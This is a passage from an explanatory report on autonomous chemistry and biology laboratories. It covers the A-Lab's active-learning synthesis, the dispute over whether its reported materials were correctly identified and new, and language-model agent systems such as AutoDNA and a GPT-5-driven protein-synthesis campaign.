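The team's best-documented success with this rule is CaFe₂P₂O₉. The literature models proposed four recipes at 1,100 °C (sets A to D below). All four gave glassy products with little of the target, probably because the samples melted. Using ARROWS³, the A-Lab then repeated them at 800 °C.

| Set | Calcium source | Iron source | Phosphate source | Result at 800 °C |
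|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CaCO₃ | Fe₂O₃ | (NH₄)₂HPO₄ | Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ |
| B | CaO | Fe₂O₃ | (NH₄)₂HPO₄ | Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ |
| C | Ca(OH)₂ | Fe₂O₃ | (NH₄)₂HPO₄ | Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ |
| D | CaO | Fe₃O₄ | NH₄H₂PO₄ | Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ |
| E | CaO | Fe₂O₃ | NH₄H₂PO₄ | Similar to A–D |
| F | CaO | Fe₃O₄ | (NH₄)₂HPO₄ | Peaks that matched no known compound |

The calcium phosphate and iron phosphate from sets A to D left a driving force of only 8 meV per atom, so ARROWS³ searched for precursors that might not form both. Its data covered Fe₂O₃ with one phosphate precursor and Fe₃O₄ with the other, but not the opposite pairings. It therefore did not predict that those pairings would form iron phosphate, and it proposed them as sets E and F.

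Set E turned out much like the earlier recipes. Set F gave something different, and at 900 °C the A-Lab identified a new intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃. This could form the target by reacting with the calcium oxide:

2 CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ + CaO → 3 CaFe₂P₂O₉.

The driving force for this step was 77 meV per atom. The campaign ended after 13 experiments, when the target made up 75% of the product at 1,000 °C. Testing all 12 combinations of the precursors in the table at each of the four temperatures would have taken 48 experiments.

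ARROWS³ had not predicted the useful intermediate. It ruled out known bad reactions and tried pairs it had no information about, one of which worked. It also didn't need to explain the unknown peaks from set F at 800 °C, only to detect that they differed from the earlier results. A chemist might have stopped to identify the unknown substance, but reaching this target didn't require it.

### How much the chemical knowledge helped

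The team tested ARROWS³ against planning methods that used no chemical knowledge. They ran 188 experiments to make the superconductor YBCO, trying 47 precursor sets at four temperatures each, and only 10 of the experiments gave a pure product. They then counted how many of the 188 each method would have needed to find all 10. ARROWS³ needed 87, Bayesian optimisation an average of 164 and a genetic algorithm 167.

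This gap partly reflects how the team described the precursors to the other planners. Bayesian optimisation received each precursor as a separate label with no chemical properties, so a result with one barium compound did little to predict results with another. The comparison is better evidence for the value of chemical information than for a weakness in Bayesian optimisation itself. Szymanski and colleagues make a similar point, but add that no universal numerical description exists for crystalline materials.

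Finding all 10 recipes is also an unusual goal, since a laboratory normally needs only one. D-optimal design, a classical statistical method that picks the most informative experiments, found three good recipes in its first 12 experiments. ARROWS³ started more slowly and overtook it only after learning more about the reactions. If the goal were to find a single recipe, the advantage of ARROWS³ might be smaller or absent.

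People could still improve the search by changing which starting materials it included. Barium carbonate decomposes in air at about 1,000 °C, above the highest temperature in the test. ARROWS³ could learn from experiments that barium carbonate reacted poorly, but removing it from the list beforehand reduced the number of experiments needed from 87 to 70.

### Where the successes and failures came from

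The literature models proposed the recipes for 35 of the 41 successes in the original count, or 30 of 36 in the corrected count. These recipes didn't depend on feedback from the A-Lab's own experiments, so a robot could have worked through them as a fixed list. Active learning raised the yield for nine targets, including the other six successes, which had shown no yield with the first recipes.

The closed loop therefore produced fairly few of the successes, although it worked on targets for which the first recipes had failed. Choosing precursors was still difficult for the software. In the original count, only 37% of the 355 recipes produced their target. An impure product could also count as a success, and Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that many samples contained prominent by-products.

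The team attributed 11 of the 17 failures to slow reactions, with driving forces of about 50 meV per atom or less. CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed because its phosphate partly evaporated, leaving 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of 0.66, and Mo(PO₃)₅ failed because it melted and cooled into a glass. Ta₄PbO₁₁ was less stable than competing phases even in the calculations. The team suspected that errors in the calculated energies caused the last three failures.

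Chemists have standard remedies for slow reactions, such as grinding the product and heating it again, or using a hotter furnace. ARROWS³ could not choose any of these. The researchers tried them by hand on all 11 targets, using a higher temperature for six and regrinding for the other five. Each method produced one of the target compounds. Adding these options to the search space would be a narrow improvement and, on this evidence, a modest one.

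ARROWS³ could not detect the suspected errors in the database because it treated the database as correct. Even when it ran out of recipes for a target, it could not identify the target itself as a mistake. For example, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ gave LaMnO₃ instead. The calculations rated LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, but chemists have often made it, so the researchers concluded that its calculated energy was probably too high and that La₅Mn₅O₁₆ had only looked stable in comparison.

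### Which decisions the A-Lab made

The table divides the five decisions in a campaign between the A-Lab's software and the people who built and ran it.

| Decision | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| What question to ask | Applied the stability filters | Decided to make compounds that were predicted to be stable, set the filters and chose the final 58 |
| What search space and objective to use | Proposed the first precursor sets and temperatures | Chose yield as the objective, 50% as the stopping point, the stock of precursors and the four-hour heating time |
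| Which experiment comes next | Chose new precursors and temperatures after a failure | Wrote the rule for ranking them |
| What a measurement shows | Identified the compounds and estimated their proportions | Supplied the reference structures and took over when a fit was poor |
| What to do when something breaks | Replaced recipes that failed | Tried regrinding and hotter furnaces, questioned the database and dealt with equipment faults |

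Each program had a narrow job and relied on decades of work by human chemists. The recipe models used thousands of papers in which chemists had already worked out which ingredients to combine. The X-ray software used crystal structures that other researchers had measured, and the pairwise rule came from earlier studies in which researchers observed powders reacting in an X-ray beam. The A-Lab is good evidence that narrow programs can use this earlier work to plan syntheses without general reasoning during each campaign.

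An AI restricted to chemistry could also draw on published syntheses, as the A-Lab did. Planning is harder for a material with no close relatives in the literature. Most of the A-Lab's successes came from its first recipes, which worked best when a similar compound already had a published synthesis. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of how narrow planning would perform on an unfamiliar material.

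## Whether the A-Lab's materials were identified correctly and were new

The A-Lab counted a target as made when its software found the target's X-ray diffraction pattern in the powder, so its success rate depends on that analysis. According to Chemistry World (2024), Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted objections on X soon after the A-Lab paper appeared in November 2023, then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a fuller critique. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

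The dispute is about whether the powders contained the intended crystal structures, whether those compounds were new to science, and whether the software planned the syntheses well. These are separate questions, because a planner can find a good recipe for a compound that chemists have known for decades, and a laboratory can make a new compound and misidentify it.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

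Atoms in a crystal occupy a repeating set of positions, called sites. In an ordered compound, each element has its own sites, while in a compound with compositional disorder, different elements share the same sites at random. For example, sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal, called a solid solution, in which each metal site holds either sodium or potassium. The composition of a solid solution can vary continuously, so there is no obvious point at which it becomes a different material.

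Databases of calculated materials handle disorder badly. Density functional theory, the method behind the A-Lab's list of targets, works with whole atoms in fixed places and can't put a quarter of a nickel atom on a site. Leeman and colleagues list several ways to approximate disorder, such as calculating many possible arrangements of the atoms, but these take more computing time. As far as they know, the Materials Project uses none of them. It therefore lists a material as ordered even if its atoms mix at random in a real sample.

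Furnace temperatures make random mixing more likely. Mixing lowers a crystal's free energy by T × S, where T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy of mixing. If a fraction x of the metal sites holds one element and the rest hold another, the entropy per metal site is

S = −k[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)],

where k is Boltzmann's constant. One of the A-Lab's targets, Mg₃NiO₄, has one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, so x is 0.25. At 1,000 °C, fully random mixing would lower the free energy by about 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom when the oxygen is included. By comparison, Szymanski and colleagues calculated a driving force of only 11 meV per atom for forming the ordered compound. This rough estimate leaves out the energy that disorder costs, but it helps explain why a furnace can produce a disordered crystal when calculations at absolute zero favour an ordered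 one.

### What X-rays can distinguish

Mg₃NiO₄ is also a good example of how to test for order. Its atoms are arranged as in rock salt. In the predicted ordered version, nickel sits at the corners of each repeating cube and magnesium at the centres of the faces. One layer of metal atoms therefore has equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms, and the next, half a cube higher, has only magnesium.

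At a certain angle, the X-rays scattered by neighbouring layers are exactly out of step and partly cancel. If f is the strength with which an atom scatters X-rays, the amplitude that remains is proportional to

(f_Ni + f_Mg) − 2f_Mg = f_Ni − f_Mg.

The ordered version should have an extra diffraction peak at about 21.1°. The oxygen atoms' contributions cancel out at this angle. In a disordered crystal, every layer has the same average mixture of metals, so the layers' contributions also cancel completely and there is no peak.

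The height of such a peak depends on the square of the difference in scattering strength between the ions, and an ion's scattering strength roughly follows its number of electrons. A nickel ion has 16 more electrons than a magnesium ion, so order in Mg₃NiO₄ should be easy to see. Another target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, contains tin and antimony ions with 46 electrons each, so its ordered and disordered versions have almost identical X-ray patterns.

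The measured pattern for Mg₃NiO₄ has no peak at 21.1°. The A-Lab team had predicted an ordered structure, but Leeman and colleagues found that the structure file it supplied for the fit had magnesium and nickel mixed at random. They also checked the composition from the width of the repeating cube, which is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In a mixture of the two, the width should change almost in proportion to the composition. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, which gives a nickel fraction of

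(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.

The recipe called for 0.25, so the powder had the right composition. But it was a solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a series that chemists had studied for years. Another route might still produce the ordered compound.

### How the software fitted the patterns

In Rietveld refinement, the pattern-fitting step that gave the A-Lab its percentages, a common score for the match between the calculated and measured patterns is

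R_wp = √[Σw(y_measured − y_calculated)² / Σw(y_measured)²],

where y is the X-ray intensity at each angle and w gives more weight to the more reliable points. A perfect match scores zero.

Szymanski and colleagues trained a program to lower this score in as few steps as possible. At each step, it chose which quantity to adjust and by how much. They trained it on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, where it recovered reasonably accurate proportions. This was narrow preparation for the targets, which covered 33 elements and often had far more complicated structures.

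A low score is also weak evidence that the structure is correct. A missing peak can affect the score as little as slightly wrong peak shapes do, even when that peak would show whether the compound is ordered. A low score doesn't rule out a better explanation that nobody has tried. Leeman and colleagues argue that a claim to a new material requires a comparison with the known materials that could be present instead, including leftover ingredients.

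### The four errors

The A-Lab team reported 41 compounds from the 17-day run and two more that it made by hand afterwards, Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂. The critics examined all 43. By the A-Lab's own analysis, the target made up less than half of the powder in seven of them. The critics looked for four kinds of error in the other 36 and found at least one in 35, with several in some compounds.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
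|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 | Many significant peaks for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ had no match |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
| There is no evidence of order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆, whose pattern fits a known compound with 2% nickel oxide |
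| The compound was already in the main database of crystal structures | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, reported in 1993 |

The critics based their estimate that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered materials on the 24 compounds in the third row. Five of these belong to one family of lead and antimony oxides, with iron, indium, hafnium, tin or zirconium replacing some of the antimony. Chemists described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986.

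Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ with four known substances. Two were unreacted starting materials, and the other two were barium compounds that made up 44% and 21% of the powder. On this reading, the reaction was incomplete and the A-Lab had mistaken a mixture for its target.

The critics accepted only three compounds as correctly made, or 5% of the 58 targets. They found convincing X-ray evidence for one of these, CaFe₂P₂O₉, which the A-Lab made using active learning after its first four recipes failed. All three had appeared in earlier publications.

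The critique's evidence is stronger for some compounds than for others. The critics didn't have the original measurements, so they reconstructed the X-ray patterns from published graphs, and they don't claim their fits are definitive. Their case is strong where a predicted peak is clearly absent, as with Mg₃NiO₄. For compounds such as MgTi₂NiO₆, X-rays can barely distinguish the ordered version from the disordered one, so the critics can fairly call the ordered version unproven, but the pattern doesn't rule it out.

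### Ceder's reply

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave's first objections on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he supplied more data and argued that it confirmed the A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could refine the data better. He wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", and the best human analysis would not have tested that.

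This is a reasonable defence of the experiment. If experts had corrected every X-ray fit during the run, the experiment would have tested a laboratory that relied on experts. A quick automatic analysis can also be useful even if it isn't good enough to publish. To choose the next recipe, the A-Lab mainly needed to know which compound made up most of the powder, and its team maintains that the software usually got this right. People could then examine the promising samples more carefully.

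Ceder's group also argued that the system could quickly prove that a substance can be made, before chemists take over to improve the synthesis. Leeman and colleagues reject this, because misreading a pattern leaves it unknown whether the target formed. The defence is also weaker for the published claims than for the run, because experts could have checked the results after the autonomous run and before the team announced 41 novel compounds.

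Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach was interesting and deserved publication in a leading journal. But she agreed with the critics that the software was wrong to treat each new composition as a new compound, because the composition of an inorganic solid can change while its overall structure stays the same. She thought a knowledgeable person should analyse the data until AI systems learn to allow for mixed sites.

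### What the team corrected

The team revised its paper more than two years after publication, on 19 January 2026 according to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese-language book about AI and research. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They changed the paper's title accordingly. They also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which was in the training data by mistake and so was not new even to the platform.

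The researchers then analysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, because known compounds could produce similar patterns. Reviewers for the journal checked the new analysis. For each of the 36, Szymanski and colleagues say they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. This partly provides the comparison with known materials that the critics had asked for.

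The number 36 appears on both sides of the dispute but refers to different sets of compounds. The table compares the main counts.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Compounds the team first reported from the 17-day run |
| 43 of 58 | The same 41 and the two made by hand |
| 36 of the 43 | Samples that the A-Lab's analysis put above 50% target, including the two made by hand |
| 3 of 58 | Compounds the critics accepted as correctly made |
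| 36 of 57 | Compounds from the 17-day run that the team confirmed in its correction |

The share of individual recipes that produced their target also fell, from 37% to 30%.

The gap between 3 and 36 comes partly from different standards. In the corrected paper, a synthesis succeeds if it produces either the ordered target or a partially disordered version of it. Szymanski and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that calculations can't represent partial atoms and that other projects screen materials the same way. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected treating the two versions as the same material, because disorder can change a compound's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. An engineer who wanted the predicted properties would need to know which version the A-Lab had made, but the count of 36 combines both.

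The correction makes it much more credible that the powders contained compounds of the intended general type, but two kinds of evidence are still missing. The first is proof that the compounds are ordered, which for some of them would need another technique, such as neutron diffraction. The second is a measurement of the elements in the product. The team confirmed its successes from diffraction patterns, but the predicted X-ray pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄, for example, is almost identical to that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, so the pattern alone is poor evidence that calcium entered the crystal.

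### Four meanings of "novel"

The team's explanation of what it meant by "new" fits only part of the original paper. Szymanski and colleagues wrote that every target was new to the laboratory because none appeared in the data used to train its recipe software. But they also said in the same sentence that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets before. That claim about the scientific literature turned out to be badly wrong.

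A material can be new in at least four ways, and three of the disputed compounds give different results.

| Meaning of "new" | Mg₃NiO₄ | MnAgO₂ | CaFe₂P₂O₉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the recipe software's training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absent from the main database of crystal structures | Yes | No, added in 2021 | Yes |
| Absent from the scientific literature | No, reported in 1992 | No, reported in 2007 | Only when the team submitted its paper |
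| A new arrangement of atoms | Not demonstrated | No | Only when the team submitted its paper |

The first meaning matters for testing a planner because, if the software already had a recipe for the target, it could succeed by copying it. A compound that chemists have known since 1992 can therefore be a fair test if the software had no recipe for it, but making that compound doesn't add a new material to science.

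The second meaning is convenient because software can check it, but it depends on how complete the database is. The entry for MnAgO₂ appeared 14 years after the first report of its synthesis. Calling CaFe₂P₂O₉ new is more understandable, because mineralogists described it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, after the A-Lab team had submitted its manuscript.

The corrected supplement compares 42 compounds with earlier literature, covering those that the A-Lab or its researchers made and those whose results remained inconclusive. For 38, Szymanski and colleagues cite an earlier report of the compound or of a close relative, often with disorder. They found none for CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. The critics had disputed the evidence for all four, in three cases because the original fits were extremely poor. The A-Lab may have made a few new compounds, but the evidence for them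 is weak.

### DeepMind's predicted crystals

The same doubts apply to much larger collections of predicted materials. On the day the A-Lab paper appeared, Google DeepMind announced GNoME, an AI system that had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. According to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai*, DeepMind judged 380,000 of these to be stable, and outside researchers have made 736, fewer than one in 500 of the stable structures.

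Leeman and colleagues looked at a small part of the GNoME database and noticed ordered versions of known disordered materials there too. They add that DeepMind's paper never mentions compositional disorder. Their two-thirds figure shouldn't be applied to all of GNoME, because it comes from the A-Lab's successes, and the A-Lab team had selected its targets for properties such as stability in air.

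Disorder can inflate the number of predicted materials. A single solid solution covers a continuous range of compositions, but a database of ordered structures can list a separate compound at each simple ratio of the elements, and several arrangements of the atoms for each ratio. Each entry may be a sensible calculation, but in the laboratory they would all be one material with a variable composition.

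Predictions can also be wrong about the structure of a real compound. The A-Lab reported making Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, and an earlier paper had already mentioned a compound of this composition. When Yamamoto and colleagues worked out its structure, they found that its atomic layers were stacked differently from the database's prediction.

However, DeepMind's researchers worked from a 2021 copy of the crystal database, and other scientists have since discovered some of the materials DeepMind predicted. The critics agree that this is a success. These discoveries suggest that the method can find real compounds, but they don't show how many of the remaining predictions describe ordered materials that a furnace could produce.

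### Planning, interpretation and claims

The correction did little to weaken the evidence for the A-Lab's active learning. It removed five successes, all from first recipes, and kept the six that depended on active learning. The critics consider one of those six, CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound with the best X-ray evidence.

The planner still relied on the X-ray software to determine when to stop and which reactions had occurred. In the search for Mg₃NiO₄, the A-Lab recorded that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide had formed MgNiO₂. The planning software treated MgNiO₂ and Mg₃NiO₄ as separate compounds, although both compositions belong to the same continuous series. Its rule about reactions between distinct compounds poorly describes powders that gradually mix. Better ranking of recipes wouldn't fix this, because the error is in how the software represents the materials.

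The supplement's literature table also roughly indicates how the A-Lab performed on unfamiliar targets. The team obtained 38 of the 44 targets that had an earlier report of the same or a related compound, counting the inconclusive ones and the two made by hand. It obtained 4 of the 13 that had no such report. Those 13 may have been harder to make or less stable than the calculations suggested, so the difference doesn't measure the quality of the planning alone.

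Automated interpretation failed more clearly. The software looked for the best match among the structures it had, and its predicted structures were all ordered. A narrow method could do better by fitting both an ordered and a disordered model to every X-ray pattern and checking whether any peak distinguishes them. It could also flag cases where X-rays can't distinguish the two. People would first have to realise that disorder was a likely explanation and build the comparison into the software. That takes knowledge of crystals and the chemical literature, which an AI restricted to chemistry could have.

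Missing software only partly explains the novelty claim, which was mainly a human error that the limits of the databases made easier to make. According to Leeman and colleagues, the original paper says that the team substituted a disordered structure when it suspected that disorder had caused a poor fit. The researchers therefore recognised the problem in some cases and still presented the results as novel compounds. None of the A-Lab's programs was designed to search the literature for related disordered compounds or to decide what "novel" should mean.

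The A-Lab's failure to interpret its results correctly may be harder to fix than the wording of a paper. The lab ran about 21 experiments a day, but critics point out that if people have to analyse the results before anyone can trust them, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one.

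## Laboratories run by language-model agents

The A-Lab used a separate program for each task, such as proposing precursors or reading X-ray patterns. Other teams have given much of this work to a general-purpose language model. The model only produces text, so programmers connect it to software that passes its output to search engines, databases and instruments and returns the results. Zhu and Cai call this software the harness. They distinguish it from the model because a better harness can improve results without any change to the model.

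### From a typed request to a running experiment

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that makes, copies and reads DNA. Its software consists of six language-model agents that send each other messages in ordinary language. They handle a request as follows:

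1. A planning agent drafts a procedure, with help from an agent that searches scientific papers.
2. A third agent knows which reagents are in stock, and the planner drops any procedure that needs something else.
3. A programming agent turns the procedure into code for the instruments and checks the code against their documentation.
4. An execution agent schedules the instruments, runs the code and returns the results.
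5. If the results fall short, a sixth agent suggests a reason and the planner revises the procedure.

To write working code, the programming agent needs information about what each machine can do. It reads the technical documentation and breaks each machine's abilities into "atomic services", which are single operations with a plain-language description and a command. A thermal cycler, which holds tubes at set temperatures, has two services, one to set the temperature and one to start the reaction.

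The team tried this on a test for a particular genetic sequence. The test copies the sequence at a constant temperature and uses fluorescence to show whether it was in the sample. The planner wrote three steps (mix, incubate, measure) without consulting any papers. The programming agent wrote working code for the robotic arms, pipettes, thermal cyclers and fluorescence readers when it had atomic services to work with, but without them it produced an outline that no instrument could run.

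Without being asked, the agent also added a command to close the tubes during incubation, which prevents evaporation. When it checked its code, it found that it had left out a reagent transfer and would have heated and measured empty wells. The corrected run gave fluorescence readings statistically equivalent to those from the same test done by hand.

### The first chemistry agents

Two earlier systems, both built on GPT-4, established this way of working. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) connected the model to web search, instrument documentation, a program for running code and automated laboratory equipment. They tested this system, Coscientist, on six tasks, including optimising palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, a family of reactions that join two organic molecules.

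*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, a system with 18 tools designed by experts. ChemCrow planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three organocatalysts, small organic molecules that speed up reactions.

In both projects, people chose the goals and the tools. The models planned the experiments, and in the cross-coupling task Coscientist also tried to improve the reaction conditions. Zhu and Cai accept that both systems closed parts of the experimental loop, but note that a few demonstrations can't show how often rare hazards occur. Experts still had to judge whether a procedure made scientific sense.

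Ramos, Collison and White (2025) report in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* that human evaluators gave ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy, against 4.79 for GPT-4 alone. Much of ChemCrow's competence therefore seems to have come from its specialised chemistry software, which a system restricted to chemistry could also use.

### GPT-5 and the cost of making a protein

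In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report a much larger campaign at the cloud laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. A cloud laboratory is a robotic facility that customers control through software. GPT-5 planned the laboratory's experiments on cell-free protein synthesis. This technique makes proteins in lysate, the liquid from broken-open cells, instead of in living cells. The mixture also needs a DNA template, amino acids, salts and a source of energy.

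The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the amount from its fluorescence. The objective was to minimise

cost per gram = cost of one litre of mixture / grams of protein made per litre.

The baseline recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, made 2.4 grams of protein per litre at a cost of $1,676, or $698 per gram. The best recipe from the GPT-5 campaign made 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which is 27% more protein per litre at a 40% lower cost per gram.

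GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, plus controls. For every recipe, GPT-5 listed the volume of each variable ingredient in a structured file. Ginkgo's software checked the file and turned it into instrument commands. The robots then mixed, incubated and measured the samples. GPT-5 received the protein concentrations, wrote notes on the trends and designed the next batch.

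GPT-5 had no example recipes or data for the first round. Joy Jiao, who helped run the GPT-5 side of the work, said in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that both teams were somewhat surprised when its first recipes made any protein.

The campaign ran for six rounds over six months and tested 29,527 different recipes. People changed the conditions several times along the way.

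| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Reformulated several stock solutions |
| 2 | 32 | Returned the first round's data to GPT-5 |
| 3 | 64 | Began to add reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Improved the lysate and the DNA template. Gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer, more detailed data and the paper describing the baseline recipe |
| 5 | 62 | Kept a similar approach |
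| 6 | 128 | Selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against an expert-written rubric |

Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instrument protocols, made the lysate and stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, copies of the same recipe gave very different results. GPT-5 noted the problem, but people tested the stock solutions by hand and corrected them.

GPT-5's most interesting contribution was a list of more than 20 reagents to try, which a standard Bayesian optimiser could not have added. It identified nucleotide triphosphates, the building blocks of RNA, as a major expense and suggested cheaper ingredients that might let the mixture make or regenerate them. Some of these ingredients were already central to the Stanford recipe, which GPT-5 had not yet received. Staff bought the commercially available reagents on the list, and several ended up in the best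 recipes.

### How much of the saving came from GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that models can now propose experiments, run them, learn from the results and "decide what to do next". GPT-5 chose the recipes, but the 40% cost saving came from the whole project, and Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, warns against crediting AI with all of it.

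The results improved sharply in the fourth round, but the team changed the lysate, the DNA template, GPT-5's tools and its information all at once, so nobody can tell from this campaign how much each change helped. By then, GPT-5 had received the recipe it was trying to beat.

The reported costs allow a rough estimate of how much Ginkgo's standard procedure, another human contribution, lowered the cost. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the baseline's cost. Ginkgo's procedure used 25% lysate by volume and 5 nanomolar DNA, compared with 30% and 8.7 nanomolar in the Stanford recipe, and GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. The smaller amounts account for about $330 of the fall in the price of a litre of the mixture. If a litre had still made 2.4 grams of protein, this alone would have reduced the cost from $698 to about $560 per gram, half of the total saving. However, using less lysate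 in the Stanford recipe might well have produced less protein, so GPT-5's choices may have helped to make the cheaper mixture work.

Smith and colleagues also took the baseline's cost and yield from the Stanford paper, so differences between the laboratories in lysate quality or equipment could account for part of the gap. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the work. Jewett, whose laboratory set the baseline, nevertheless told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

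Smith and colleagues report that only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the volume of a required buffer and exceeded the well's volume limit. In the other, it converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so the only reagents it added were glucose and ribose. But the team had asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some failed the automatic checks, so the low error rate reflects the combined performance of GPT-5 and the checking software.

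The recipes were also partly specific to the green protein. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, six appeared on a standard gel and a different assay detected nine.

### AutoDNA's search and its week-long run

AutoDNA's agents had more freedom to define their own search. Wu and colleagues asked them to improve enzymatic DNA synthesis, with a high yield and a short reaction time as the goals. The enzyme adds one DNA letter carrying a chemical block that stops the strand from growing further, and another step removes the block before the next letter is added.

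If each addition succeeds with probability p, the share of strands complete after n additions is pⁿ. AutoDNA's success rate averaged 97.7% per addition on an eight-letter strand, which would leave about 83% of strands complete. At the same rate, only about 10% would be complete after 100 letters, so a small improvement in the rate would greatly increase the share of long strands that are complete.

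The agents first compared two washing buffers and kept the better one. They then added a surfactant, a detergent-like substance, and increased the concentrations of the enzyme, its cobalt cofactor and the blocked letters. This raised the yield above 98%. When they tested a shorter reaction, the yield fell and they stopped.

People had set the two goals but had not listed the variables, so the agents chose the search space, picked the experiments and interpreted the yields. Wu and colleagues call the outcome comparable to earlier work by human experts. The agents could search the literature for methods that chemists had already developed, which weakens the result as evidence of invention.

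AutoDNA's longest task was to store digital information in DNA and read it back. The system translated the data into DNA letters, made 78 strands, stored and sequenced them, and recovered the original content. Over 162.9 hours, 25 instruments performed 9,365 steps, about one a minute, and the only human work was restocking reagents.

These figures come from a 2025 preprint. The team published a later version in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. According to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, that version describes 11,382 operations and error-free recovery of the data. People still refill supplies and maintain the machines.

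Coordinating a run of nearly a week is impressive, but the run involved less scientific planning than its length suggests. The agents had already worked out how to synthesise DNA, so they retrieved the saved procedure. The step count includes every call to an atomic service, and making a strand repeats the same cycle for each base. The shorter campaign to improve the synthesis is therefore better evidence of planning.

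AutoDNA also had to share instruments between experiments. When one experiment needed a heater that another was using, the programming agent rewrote that experiment's code to use an available thermal cycler instead. In the synthesis campaign, running similar procedures together reduced the time from 1,435 minutes to 399. An ordinary scheduling program could handle much of this if someone specified which machines could replace each other.

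### Agents for qubits and X-rays

In *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a system at the University of Oxford that left more of the planning decisions to people. The system adjusts the microwave pulses that control superconducting qubits, the basic units of one kind of quantum computer. The right settings drift, so researchers have to recalibrate them from time to time.

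The hardest task was to find a pulse frequency and strength that would make two neighbouring qubits interact. The researchers told the agents to increase the strength or move the frequency closer to the qubits' own frequencies after a success, and to do the reverse after a failure. In a three-hour run capped at 100 experiments, the agents found working settings for less than $5 in model costs.

An ordinary program could follow this rule if it knew which experiments had succeeded. Judging success was harder because it required interpreting plots, which Cao and colleagues say is difficult to program. They gave the models example plots, which made the models' judgements more accurate. In one calibration, an agent detected that a plot contained too few oscillations to determine a frequency, so it repeated the measurement over a longer period.

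The models also turned written instructions into code. The best one reached 97% accuracy on a test of 80 instructions. The researchers first had to document each experiment and write the code to run it. They compare this work to preparing manuals for new PhD students, but acknowledge that it could take considerable effort in a laboratory with poor records.

The AI X-ray scientist, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026, sets up and runs X-ray experiments. Arun Bansil's team at Northeastern University developed it with the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory. According to *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026), the system can change its approach during an experiment but leaves the "big questions" to people. The university's announcement is weak evidence about how much planning the model did, because it gives no success rate and doesn't explain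 what people prepared.

### Planner or translator

These projects show that a general-purpose model can run certain experiments, but not that the experiments need general reasoning, since a narrower system might have run them too. The model may also have contributed mainly by translating a scientist's request into commands for the equipment.

The table shows who made each of the five decisions in the three best-documented systems.

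| Decision | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | AutoDNA | Quantum agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What question to ask | People | People | People |
| What search space and objective to use | People, with extra reagents suggested by GPT-5 | People set the objective and agents chose the variables | People |
| Which experiment comes next | GPT-5 | Agents | Agents, using a rule from people |
| What a measurement shows | Fixed software calculated the amounts and GPT-5 looked for explanations | Agents | Agents, using example plots from people |
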